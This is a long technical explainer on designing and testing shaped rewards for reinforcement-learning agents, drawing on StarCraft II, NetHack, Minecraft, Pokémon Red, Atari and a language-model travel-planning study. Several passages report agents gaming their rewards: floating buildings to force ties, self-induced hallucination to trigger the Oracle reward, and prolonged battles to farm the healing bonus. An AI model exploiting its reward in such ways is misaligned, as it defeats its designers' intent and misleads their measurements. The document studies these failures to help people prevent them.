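The other finding came by accident, when a team member who was debugging set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Its shaped reward was about the same as before, which Berner and colleagues think is why training had missed the improvement. Even in a very strong agent, the shaped reward could fail to reflect a real gain in win rate.

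### Two ways to avoid playing StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players mine resources, build an army and try to destroy every enemy building. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) compared two rewards for agents playing against the easiest built-in opponent. One was 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The other was the change in the score that Blizzard, the game's maker, shows players after a game. This score adds up a player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings.

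"StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning" reports tests of three kinds of neural network, with 100 different settings for each method and 600 million training steps per run. None of the agents won a game. The most successful agent trained on game results learned to lift its buildings into the air, out of the enemy's reach, until the game ended in a tie at the 30-minute limit. Most agents trained on the in-game score left their first workers mining and built nothing else.

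Both strategies make sense given the rewards. Under the true reward, a tie was worth more than a loss and much easier to achieve than a win. Under the score, mining earned reward immediately, while building a soldier only exchanged resources for a unit that added the same amount to the total. More workers would have raised the score later, but the agents mostly didn't discover this. Since no agent won, the experiment can't show which reward is better for learning to win, but it shows that the true reward can also lead to an evasive strategy.

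*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) got further with an agent that divided its decisions into levels. The handcrafted reward was more useful when the game was harder. A reward for winning worked about as well against weak opponents, but did relatively poorly at difficulty 7 out of 10.

Blizzard's score, by contrast, didn't always rise with the share of games won, especially at low difficulty, because an agent busy raising its score could miss the best moment to attack the enemy's base. Waiting probably does more harm against a weak opponent, who can be beaten early. So even within one game, whether a hand-written reward works better at high or low difficulty can depend on the reward.

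AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached professional level in 2019, learned first from recordings of human games, then from wins and losses rather than the score, with some extra reward for following human players' build orders. As Berner and colleagues note, it also trained in a league in which some agents specialised in beating particular others. Human examples gave it a sensible way to start a game, which neither of the 2017 rewards had done.

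### Language-model preferences in NetHack and milestones in Minecraft

Researchers often use the score in NetHack, a dungeon game, as the reward, although agents can raise it by hunting easy monsters instead of making progress. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a language model to choose between pairs of in-game messages, then trained a reward function to predict its choices. An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Training on both rewards worked better still.

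The combination went wrong in one task, finding a character called the Oracle. The agent learned to make itself hallucinate, which made other creatures look like the Oracle and triggered the reward for finding it. Klissarov and colleagues use the term misalignment by composition for this problem, in which combining rewards can cause unintended behaviour even though each leads to acceptable behaviour alone. Testing each part of a reward separately would not reveal it.

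In Minecraft, a player has to make a series of tools before they can mine a diamond. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner and colleagues (2023) gave their agent, DreamerV3, a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items in a game, from a log to the diamond. DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds without human examples or a curriculum. These milestones are unusually safe, since the agent is rewarded for each one only once per game and nearly all of them are necessary for the diamond. But Hafner and colleagues gave the milestone rewards to every learning algorithm they compared and didn't test a reward for the diamond alone, so it's unclear how much the milestones contributed.

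### What each repair cost in Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is a role-playing game in which the player explores a large world, trains a team of creatures and defeats the leaders of a series of gyms. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on roughly the first fifth of the game, which they divided into seven milestones. An agent had 10,240 button presses, plus 2,048 more for every story event it completed. It could earn four kinds of reward:

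- 2 for each story event, such as winning a battle against another trainer
- 0.005 for each new square it visited
- 2.5 times the share of a creature's health that it restored
- 0.5 for each level its creatures gained, falling to an eighth of a point once their levels added up to 22

Pleines and colleagues then removed or changed one reward at a time and trained each version five times. All the agents in this table started with the creature Squirtle.

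| Version | Milestones, out of 7 | Beat the first gym leader | Reached Cerulean City |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four rewards | 4.2 | 99% | 85% |
| No reward for levels | 4.6 | 95% | 79% |
| No reward for healing | 3.9 | 99% | 91% |
| Ten times the reward for exploring | 1.0 | 4% | 0% |
| No reward for exploring | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Skilled human players | 7 | 100% | 100% |

Without the reward for exploring, agents visited an average of 35 squares and reached no milestones. Making the reward ten times as large was nearly as bad as removing it, because agents then did little except explore, and avoided battles and menus to save time. In an average game, agents earned about 21 points from new squares and 104 from events with the original weights, compared with about 164 from squares and 33 from events with the larger weight.

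The reward for healing caused the clearest harm. Restoring a badly injured creature could earn almost 2.5, more than a story event, and the agent lost nothing when the creature was hurt again. A bonus for each step closer to a goal has the same fault if there is no penalty for stepping back. Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur exploited the healing reward by prolonging battles with wild creatures called Zubats almost indefinitely, since Bulbasaur and Zubats can drain health from each other. These agents healed about 400 times per game, compared with 13 times for agents that started with Squirtle.

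None of the agents that started with Bulbasaur reached Cerulean City with the healing reward, while 26% reached it without the reward. But without it, agents stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, which heal creatures and determine where the player restarts after the whole team faints. Teams fainted about ten times per game, and each time the agent had to walk back from its home town. Among agents that started with Squirtle, the share that beat the second gym leader fell from 27% to 7% without the reward, although results varied so much between runs that this drop is uncertain.

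Potential-based shaping on the team's health would have eliminated the net reward from the endless battles, but the experiments didn't include it. This shaping might also have weakened the incentive to visit Pokémon Centers, which was useful for a reason the designers hadn't written into the reward.

The reward for levels was unnecessary. Agents without it reached slightly more milestones, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Their strongest creatures were at almost the same level. Creatures gain levels by winning battles, which already earned the event reward.

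Even the event reward was a poor measure of progress. Agents with all four rewards completed an average of 52 events per game, compared with 50 for skilled people, but none of these agents finished the section, while every human player did. An optional conversation could earn as much as a gym badge, and agents often skipped the second badge.

Small differences in timing also affected the agents' choices. When they could pick their first creature, they consistently took Charmander, a poor choice against the first gym leader. The two alternatives were one or two button presses further away, so choosing them delayed the reward for picking a creature. The gym battle came more than 3,000 steps later, so the discount factor of 0.997 reduced the weight of its reward to about 0.0001.

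Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that agents with heavily shaped rewards can beat the first two gym leaders, but often get stuck repeating actions, opening menus or wandering. Their system adds several mechanisms against loops and repeated button presses, along with another dense reward. It targets tasks much earlier in the game, such as leaving the player's house and winning the first battle against a rival.

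## Adjusting or withdrawing the feedback during training

Extra reward that leads an untrained agent to its first success may mislead the same agent once it plays well. Most of the game projects kept their reward weights almost unchanged throughout training. A designer can instead reduce the feedback's influence when it isn't helping, but this requires a way to tell when that is.

| Method | Training reward for each move | What changes the feedback's influence |
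|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | r + λF | The amount of training so far |
| Learned weights | r + z(s, a)F | The true reward that the updated policy earns |
| Constraint | (1 + α)r + F | A comparison with a second policy |
| Agent's own estimates | r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) | The agent's current estimate of each state's value |

Here r is the task's own reward, F is the shaping reward, and V(s) is the agent's estimate of what state s is worth. The other new symbols are weights.

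### Fading on a schedule

The simplest schedule lowers the weight in a straight line over the first I rounds of training and then holds it constant:

λ(i) = λmax − (i/I)(λmax − λmin)

As with the action advice that Behboudian and colleagues faded out, a final weight of zero on F guarantees that the task's optimal policies are unchanged, however bad F was. Other final weights don't give this guarantee.

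A slow fade may still leave the agent little time to recover. In the earlier corridor, pacing beside the goal yields more reward than finishing if the bonus is above about 0.02. If the bonus fades evenly from 0.1 to zero, pacing is the better policy for the first 80% of the schedule. By then the agent may enter the goal so rarely that it takes a long time to discover that finishing is now better.

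A schedule can also withdraw good feedback too early. In the controlled Generals.io experiment, shaping helped only after a slow start, so fading it out by iteration 2,000 might have lost most of the benefit.

The largest test of a schedule used a novelty bonus, which rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar states and isn't hand-written for a particular game. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on 61 Atari games. An agent given the bonus at a constant weight had a 49% chance of outscoring one without it. Fading the bonus worked better, but a method that adjusted the weight separately in each game had a 59% chance of beating the fading schedule.

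In most games, that method gradually shifted weight towards the game's own score, much as a schedule would. But no single schedule would have suited every game, because in Carnival performance jumped when the method gave the bonus more weight near the end of training.

A schedule adds almost no computation to a training run, but choosing its starting weight, final weight and fade length requires extra runs, at least one for each combination tested.

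Designers can also make the feedback depend on the game situation instead of on how long training has run. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this for River Raid in *Solving Complex Sequential Decision-Making Problems by Deep Reinforcement Learning with Heuristic Rules*. In the game, shooting a fuel depot earns 80 points, but flying over it refuels the plane. Their agent shot the depots and soon ran out of fuel. They added a rule that applied only when fuel was below 60%, under which the agent lost 80 points for shooting a depot and earned 80 for flying over it. After 100 million steps, the score was about 8,000, compared with 5,000 without the rule. It is unclear whether the higher score includes the points the rule awarded for refuelling.

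### Learning a weight for each state

The River Raid designers had to know when their rule should apply. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let a second optimisation work this out. Their weight z(s, a) can differ for every state and action, and training alternates between two steps:

1. The agent plays with the reward r + z(s, a)F and updates its policy.
2. The updated policy plays for the true reward alone, and the algorithm adjusts z in the direction that should raise that reward.

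In the second step, the algorithm estimates how a small change in each weight would have altered the policy update, and whether that would have helped. If the shaping reward encourages an action that turns out badly, its weight falls. The weight can drop below zero, which turns a penalty into a reward and vice versa. Unlike the method that evolved reward weights in Quake, this one doesn't need a population of agents.

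Hu and colleagues deliberately gave their agents bad feedback in cart-pole, a pole-balancing task with games of up to 200 steps. The shaping reward penalised actions that brought the pole closer to upright. Agents that used this reward in full did badly throughout, as did agents that used Harutyunyan and colleagues' method for turning advice into a potential. In the version of the task with continuously variable force, two of the three variants of learned weights reached about 180 steps, roughly the same as PPO without shaping, and the third reached 130. The average weights had become negative, so the method had partly reversed the bad signal. New agents that started with these learned weights learned faster than plain PPO and ended up performing better.

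Random feedback was harder to correct. When shaping rewards were drawn at random from between −1 and 1, the best agents balanced the pole for about 170 steps with continuous forces, compared with about 180 for plain PPO. With a choice of fixed forces, they balanced it for about 150 steps, compared with about 170 for plain PPO.

In cart-pole, a single learned weight on the feedback worked better and faster than a separate weight for each state when the feedback was good everywhere or bad everywhere. Separate weights worked best when the feedback was right if the pole leaned one way and wrong if it leaned the other. Feedback for a complex game is more likely to be mixed like this, though cart-pole is a very small test of that case.

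The method needs a second network for the weights and a second batch of games for every policy update. The most exact variant also requires second derivatives, and computing them in full takes time that grows with the cube of the number of policy parameters. Hu and colleagues suggest cheaper approximations. They prove a formula for how the true reward changes with the weights, but not that the optimal policy stays the same, and their algorithms can only approximate the formula.

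A more basic limit is that the algorithm adjusts the weights using the true reward. In cart-pole, the agent receives −1 every time the pole falls, so the algorithm has this information from the start. In a game that the agent never wins, every policy earns the same true reward and the algorithm has no basis for changing the weights. Frequent changes to the weights can also make learning unstable, because they change what the agent is trying to maximise. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the speed of these changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

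### Comparing the agent with a second policy

Another approach is to train two policies and use one as a minimum standard for the other. Let J(π) be the average true return of the policy that learns from both rewards, and J(π_ref) that of the reference policy. The main policy trains on (1 + α)r + F, and α changes by the rule

α ← α − β[J(π) − J(π_ref)]

where β is a step size and α can't fall below zero. If the main policy earns less true reward than the reference, α rises and the true reward counts for more. In the corridor with the 0.1 bonus, finishing becomes better than pacing once α exceeds about 3.9.

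Chen and colleagues' method, which beat the fading schedule, uses a reference policy that learns from the task's reward alone. It had a 65% chance of outscoring an agent with no bonus. They also tested it in a small maze where objects in a corridor away from the goal moved to new places in every game and so kept generating novelty rewards. An agent with a constant bonus did worse there than one with no bonus, while their constrained agent did best.

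In its ideal form, the constraint requires the main policy to earn as much true reward as the best possible policy. Nobody knows that maximum in advance, so Chen and colleagues use the reward earned by the reference policy as trained so far, which makes the guarantee of optimality approximate. The two policies share much of one network to save memory. The method also has settings of its own, and the same settings gave less consistent gains with a different novelty bonus.

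If the true reward is very sparse, a policy trained on it alone may learn almost nothing, which makes it a very low standard for comparison. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) therefore uses a policy trained only on the hand-written reward as the standard. Its method, HEPO, aims to do at least as well as that policy on the true task. On 29 simulated robot tasks with expertly designed rewards, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating an agent trained on the hand-written reward alone. Agents trained on a simple sum of the two rewards did slightly worse than those trained on the hand-written reward.

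Potential-based shaping did no better than the task's reward alone in this comparison, but this was a poor test. Lee and colleagues used the existing hand-written reward as the potential, which its designers had not meant as a score for states. Used this way, a reward for speed, for example, becomes roughly a reward for speeding up.

In the same study, twelve graduate students with varying experience wrote rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The table gives the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is standard training with the expert reward.

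| How the agent used the students' rewards | Score |
|---|---|
| Hand-written reward alone | 0.44 |
| HEPO | 0.94 |
| Hand-written reward with a scheduled weight | 0.00 |
| Hand-written reward as a potential | 0.00 |

HEPO was clearly better than the hand-written reward alone for nine of the twelve functions. Many of the students' functions combined sensible components in the wrong proportions. Two had the wrong sign and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

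The constraint offers little protection against an error that serious. A policy trained only to move away from the cabinet will rarely open it, so the main policy can satisfy the constraint and still fail. The same would happen in the corridor, where a policy trained only on the bonus would pace and earn no true reward. Across the students' functions, HEPO's results correlated at 0.9 with those from training on the hand-written reward alone, which suggests that the method still depends heavily on the quality of the feedback.

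HEPO needs no more games than ordinary training because each policy plays half of them and both learn from all of them. However, it must keep two policies in memory, which Lee and colleagues expect to be a problem for large language models. In three tasks, HEPO was much less sensitive to the weight of the hand-written reward than a simple sum of the rewards was, which could save tuning runs. Lee and colleagues have not proved that it converges to the optimal policy.

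### A potential from the agent's own estimates

A designer can use the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential instead of writing one by hand. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DQN on 40 Atari games. The change takes one line of code and requires no extra gameplay. The potential improves as the agent learns, but it contains only what the agent has already learned. If the estimates start at zero and the agent has never received a reward, the potential is zero everywhere and can't help the agent find its first reward.

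For an agent that learns only the values of states, the error in each update is

r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − (1 + η)V(s) = (1 + η)[ r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

With η = 2, shaping therefore has the same effect as tripling the learning rate and dividing every reward by three. With Q-values, it also makes the differences between actions larger relative to the values. If two actions are worth 0.50 and 0.45, their Q-values with η = 2 would settle at about 0.17 and 0.12, if they settle at all. The gap is still 0.05, but a network may detect it more easily. Some of the method's benefit may come from these changes to the learning process, which have little to do with guidance.

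Adamczyk and colleagues tried six positive values of η, from 0.5 to 10, and picked the best for each game. Scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in six. Choosing the best value after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit, but when one value was used for every game, about 2 gave the best overall performance.

This method has no hand-written signal, so the closest equivalent to a deliberately wrong one is a negative η, which gives promising states a low potential. On Atari, negative values did worse than even the largest positive value tested.

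The proof of convergence covers the wrong settings for practical use. It applies when

−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

With the γ of 0.99 used on Atari, the upper limit is about 0.005, a hundredth of the smallest positive value tested. The convergence guarantee covers none of the positive values that sped up learning, though it does cover the negative values that slowed it. Learning may well converge above the proven limit too. On a seven-by-seven grid, it was fastest at about three times the proven limit, where it took roughly 20% fewer steps.

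Tuning η takes the most compute. The Atari experiments took about 1,600 days of GPU time, or 40 days per game to run seven settings of η (including zero) five times each.

### From dense to sparse reward in travel planning

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a change from dense to sparse reward at three model sizes. They used travel planning rather than a game, and trained language models to search for flights, accommodation and so on, then write an itinerary that met a budget and other requirements. The models first learned from about 1,200 successful examples.

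The dense reward gave credit for the share of requirements met, plus extra credit for meeting all of them. The partly dense reward gave credit only for satisfying a whole category of requirements or the entire request. The success-only reward gave credit only for a perfect plan. The dense-to-sparse version moved from the dense reward to the success-only reward during training. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test requests for which the plan met every requirement.

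| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Partly dense | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Success only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Dense to sparse | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The dense-to-sparse reward was best for the two smaller models and worst for the largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance, while larger ones can use the dense reward directly. The evidence that small models need staged guidance is weak. With 1,000 test requests, differences of up to about four points could be sampling error, and the dense-to-sparse reward beat the success-only reward by just 1.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters. The 5.8-point gap between the dense and dense-to-sparse rewards in the largest model is less likely to be sampling error, although another training run might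 change it.

They also tested whether the training carried over to an unfamiliar task, answering factual questions with a Wikipedia search tool. This table gives the average percentage accuracy across seven question sets.

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| Dense | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Partly dense | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
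| Success only | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| Dense to sparse | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the dense-to-sparse reward produced the best travel planner but the worst results on the questions. In the largest model, the dense reward produced the best travel planner but lowered accuracy on the questions by about five points. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting caused by overly dense rewards. But density can't be the whole explanation, because the success-only reward also lowered accuracy, by about three points.

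## Designing and testing a feedback function

Using the task metric as the reward doesn't always produce the best play. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined an agent's optimal reward as the one that leads it to the highest average score on the designer's measure. That score covers the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning. A reward can therefore be optimal for one agent and poor for another with the same task.

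### When a different reward works better

Singh and colleagues searched for the optimal reward in Hungry Thirsty, the grid game that Booth and colleagues later gave to experts. They tested 3,240 reward functions on Q-learning agents that each ran for 75,000 steps. The best function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and 0.5 or 1 when it wasn't hungry. It penalised thirst slightly, although thirst didn't count in the designer's score. Every function that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some functions made drinking so attractive that the agent seldom ate.

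In Booth and colleagues' version of the game, which restarted every 200 steps, the best reward function at the same discount factor did not depend on thirst. Evidently, a small change to a game's rules can change which reward function is best.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a different reward helps because it makes up for an agent's limits. They tested a simulated bird that looked for worms in three dead-end corridors and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. When the worm was further away than the bird could plan, every action looked worthless and the bird moved at random. An extra reward for actions it hadn't taken recently made it search more systematically. This helped a lot at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead. It gave no benefit at a depth of eight, where the bird could plan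 a route to any worm.

In another version, the bird could plan as far as it liked but couldn't see a worm until it reached the same square.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Trained on worms eaten | 0.009 |
| Trained on the best reward found | 74.5 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 115.3 |

The bird did far worse when trained on the true reward than when it moved at random, probably because it kept returning to a place where it had once found food. The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to untried actions as to eating.

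Standard textbooks give designers advice that seems to conflict with these results. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) notes that Russell and Norvig, as well as Sutton and Barto, recommend rewarding the outcome the designer wants, not the way the agent reaches it. The classic warning is a chess agent that is rewarded for capturing pieces and does so even when it loses the game. Sutton and Barto would put knowledge about good play into the agent's initial policy or value estimates instead of the reward.

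*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) formalizes this warning. In its example, an agent must pass through a state with a true reward of −1 to reach a valuable goal, and then wait a long time before it can try again. If the goal is worth 100 and a full round takes about 100 steps, good play earns about 1 per step. But if the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, the agent can earn 5 per step by staying there. It then never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step. The danger is greatest when the agent can repeat the means more easily than the end, as in a game where it can capture the same map square many times, whereas a chess piece can be captured only once.

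The textbook advice holds for the measure a designer uses to judge an agent, and for the training reward if the agent can fully optimise that measure. Agents in complex games rarely can, so a different training reward may work better. But Singh, Sorg and their colleagues found their rewards by testing many candidates against the true objective, whereas a designer who guesses that captures are useful has not tested that guess. The best reward may also change as the agent improves. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that keeps adjusting the reward during the agent's life.

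### What makes a reward easy to learn from

Reward functions with the same optimal policy can differ greatly in how fast an agent learns from them. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava square. Only about 5,000 made the intended policy optimal, and Q-learning learned that policy much sooner with some of these than with others.

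The action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best, is one property that matters. Suppose Sowerby and colleagues' agent starts at the closed end of a corridor, 59 steps from the goal, with a discount factor γ of 0.95. If it earns 1 at the goal, moving forwards from the start is worth 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. Bumping into the wall wastes a step and is worth 0.95⁶⁰, or 0.0461, so the gap is only 0.0024. If the agent instead loses 1 on every step until it reaches the goal, the wasted step adds one more penalty, worth 0.95⁵⁹. The gap is then 0.0485, twenty times as large. These gaps are comparable because both rewards stay between −1 and 1. Multiplying every reward by ten would also widen the gap tenfold, but would give the agent no new information.

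The other property is how far ahead the agent must look. Suppose a wrong turn earns 0.5 immediately and the right turn earns 1 four moves later. With a discount factor of γ, the right turn is better only if γ⁴ is above 0.5, so γ must be above 0.84. An extra 0.3 halfway along the right path lowers that threshold to 0.76. Sowerby and colleagues call the lowest discount factor at which the intended policy is best the subjective discount. A low subjective discount was a good but imperfect sign of fast learning.

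They compared several rewards in the corridor, and required an action gap of at least 0.01.

| Reward | Subjective discount |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | None, because the gap is too small |
| −1 per step | 0.92 |
| −1 per step and 1 at the goal | 0.92 |
| The same, but −0.7 on every third square | 0.95 |
| The same, but rising rewards on every third square | 0.82 |
| A separately chosen reward for every square | 0.21 |

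Giving every subgoal the same reward of −0.7 made learning slower than using no subgoals. Learning was much faster when the reward rose with each subgoal than when it stayed the same. Assigning a reward to every square worked badly when the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, was close to zero. The best reward of this kind was negative on every square before the goal, which kept the agent from preferring one of those squares over the goal.

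Sowerby and colleagues calculated the best rewards with a program that needs the intended policy as input, so a designer can't use it on an unsolved game. The general lessons still apply, but step penalties need caution. Knox explains in his lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, that adding the same number to every reward is harmless only if all games from a given state last equally long. If the agent can lose quickly, a large enough step penalty gives a quick loss a higher total reward than a long game.

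### Tests before training

People find it easier to say which of two games was better than to say how many points each deserves. A designer can therefore write down a few good and bad games, add up the reward for each, and check that the better games get higher totals. Knox and colleagues did this with published reward functions for self-driving cars, comparing a drive that crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Of the nine functions they could calculate, seven gave the crash a higher total, usually a sign that rewards for progress outweighed the penalty for crashing. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where a crash matters less.

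A function can put individual games in the right order and still encourage too much risk. Suppose a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If p is the chance of success, driving and parking are equally good when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. The agent would drive even if almost one trip in six ended in a crash. By this test, the most cautious of the nine published functions would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. In a strategy game, the same calculation shows how good an attack must be before the agent prefers it to a safe draw.

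Designers should also look for loops. If a cycle of L moves returns the agent to the same position and earns a discounted total of C, repeating it for ever earns

C / (1 − γᴸ)

A loop is dangerous if repeating it yields a higher return than finishing the task. In a large game, nobody can list every loop, but a designer can check what undoes each rewarded event, how soon the event can happen again, and whether the penalty for undoing it is as large as the reward. In Pokémon Red, these checks would have exposed the flaw in the healing reward, since injuries carried no penalty.

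Several other checks take only minutes:

- **The end of the game.** The potential should be zero there, as the guarantee for potential-based shaping requires.
- **Clipping.** Some learning programs cut every reward to between −1 and 1. Knox gives the example of a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision and a reward of 1 for arriving, which clipping would make equal in size.
- **The discount factor.** A reward's weight falls to a tenth after ln 0.1 / ln γ moves, which the designer can compare with the length of a game. That is about 229 moves with γ = 0.99 and 2,301 with γ = 0.999.
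- **Overlap.** Two bonuses for the same event add up, so the event may earn more than the designer intended.

### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison of games into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one game. A person ranks several of them, and the program ranks the same ones by their returns. The score is a version of Kendall's τ that adjusts for ties:

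σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

The driving example has four options, and so six pairs to compare, if we include a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble earns 4 on average, more than staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

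Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score if the games being compared have the same starting conditions. A small sample may also be enough to estimate the score, since scores based on 12 trajectories in Hungry Thirsty correlated highly with scores based on 1,200.

Eleven people with reinforcement learning experience then chose between pairs of reward functions for that game. Without the score, they picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time, little better than chance. With the score, they did so 93% of the time, and with both the score and a chart of the rankings, 95%. The ranking came from the task metric, so it was more reliable than a real expert's would be, and the study did not count the time needed to produce one.

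*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft. All 11 saw the returns for 15 pairs of landings and knew which landing an expert preferred, but only six saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were so small that the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The spread in the group without the score suggests that one person succeeded almost completely and the other four failed. Even with the score, people changed the weights 44 times on average.

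A feedback function can score high and still have an exploit that appears in none of the ranked games. To reduce this risk, designers can include deliberately bad games in the ranking, then add any strange behaviour that appears once training starts. A high score also doesn't predict how fast an agent will learn, because a reward given only for winning can match the designer's ranking perfectly and still be too sparse to learn from.

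### Tests that need training

The basic comparison is with an agent trained on the task reward alone. For a fair comparison, that agent may need its own tuning and a higher discount factor than the Quake agents had. Simple alternatives, such as a small step penalty or easier starting positions, are also worth testing.

Each version of the reward needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose win rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across runs that differ only in their seed. With five runs per reward, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so a true gain of 10 points could easily go undetected. With 20 runs per reward, the margin is about 5 points.

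The next step is to change the learning rate, the discount factor and, if possible, the algorithm, because designers often fit a reward to the one learner they use. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) compared functions using three algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten seeds, or 540 runs per function. That is feasible on a grid of 16 squares but not in a game where one run takes a week. Testing two or three settings on a smaller map is more realistic for such a game, although the result may not hold in the full version.

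Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they use to tune the reward. A bonus chosen for quick early progress may hold the final agent back. Saving each agent at several points during training takes little effort and would reveal a reversal like the one in the football simulator.

Knox recommends writing the shaping reward as a separate function and plotting its return beside the true return. None of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail described such a separation. If the shaped return rises while the true return stalls, the agent may have found a loophole. Counting each rewarded event helps to locate it.

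### Redesigning a bonus for territory

Imagine a game in which two players fight over a map of 400 squares. A player wins by capturing the enemy capital, and the game is a draw after 300 turns. The task reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with a discount factor of 1. Early agents rarely reach the enemy capital, so the designer adds a bonus for taking land:

```
def bonus(old, new):
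    return 0.02 * squares_captured(old, new)
```

Before training, the designer plays five short test games by hand, some deliberately badly, and calculates the total reward for each. The table also shows three later versions of the bonus.

| Test game | Task reward alone | 0.02 per capture | 0.005 per capture | 0.02 per capture, −0.02 per loss | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick win: 20 squares captured, 5 lost | 1 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1 |
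| Slow win: 60 captured, 10 lost | 1 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Draw, trading border squares: 140 captured, 140 lost | 0 | 2.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss after overexpanding: 70 captured, 10 lost | −1 | 0.40 | −0.65 | 0.20 | −1 |
| Quick loss: 5 captured, 5 lost | −1 | −0.90 | −0.98 | −1.00 | −1 |
| Alignment with the designer's ranking | 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1 |

The first version fails because the draw earns more reward than either win. Two players can keep retaking the same squares from each other, and each earns 0.02 every time it retakes one. In self-play, both copies would gain reward by continuing this exchange.

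Cutting the bonus to 0.005 puts every win above the draw and the draw above every loss. The feedback function scores below 1 only because it gives different values to games that the designer considers equally good. But the break-even test reveals a serious fault. Suppose the agent can trade squares for a safe draw worth 0.70, or launch an attack that captures 20 squares and then wins or loses the game. The attack earns 1.10 if it succeeds and −0.90 if it fails, so the agent should attack only if its chance of winning is above 80%, compared with 50% under the task reward.

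Subtracting 0.02 for each lost square makes trading worthless. However, the agent still keeps its reward for land when the game ends, so losing with a large empire earns more than a draw. The last version takes that reward back:

```
def potential(state):
    if state.game_over: return 0
    lead = my_land(state) - enemy_land(state)
    return 0.3 * clip(lead / 40, -1, 1)

def bonus(old, new):
    return potential(new) - potential(old)
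```

Both players start with equal land, so the bonuses in any complete game add up to zero and the total reward equals the task reward. Taking an empty square still earns 0.0075 immediately, as long as the lead is below 40. The potential never exceeds 0.3, so the reward is always at least 0.7 for a winning move and at most −0.7 for a losing move.

These checks can't show whether the bonus for land helps the agent learn to win. The agent might chase empty squares and leave its capital undefended, and so learn more slowly than it would from wins and losses alone. To find out, the designer could train agents with and without the bonus at two learning rates, using five seeds for each combination, for a total of 20 runs. Every agent would play the same set of opponents after 20 million turns of training and again after 100 million.

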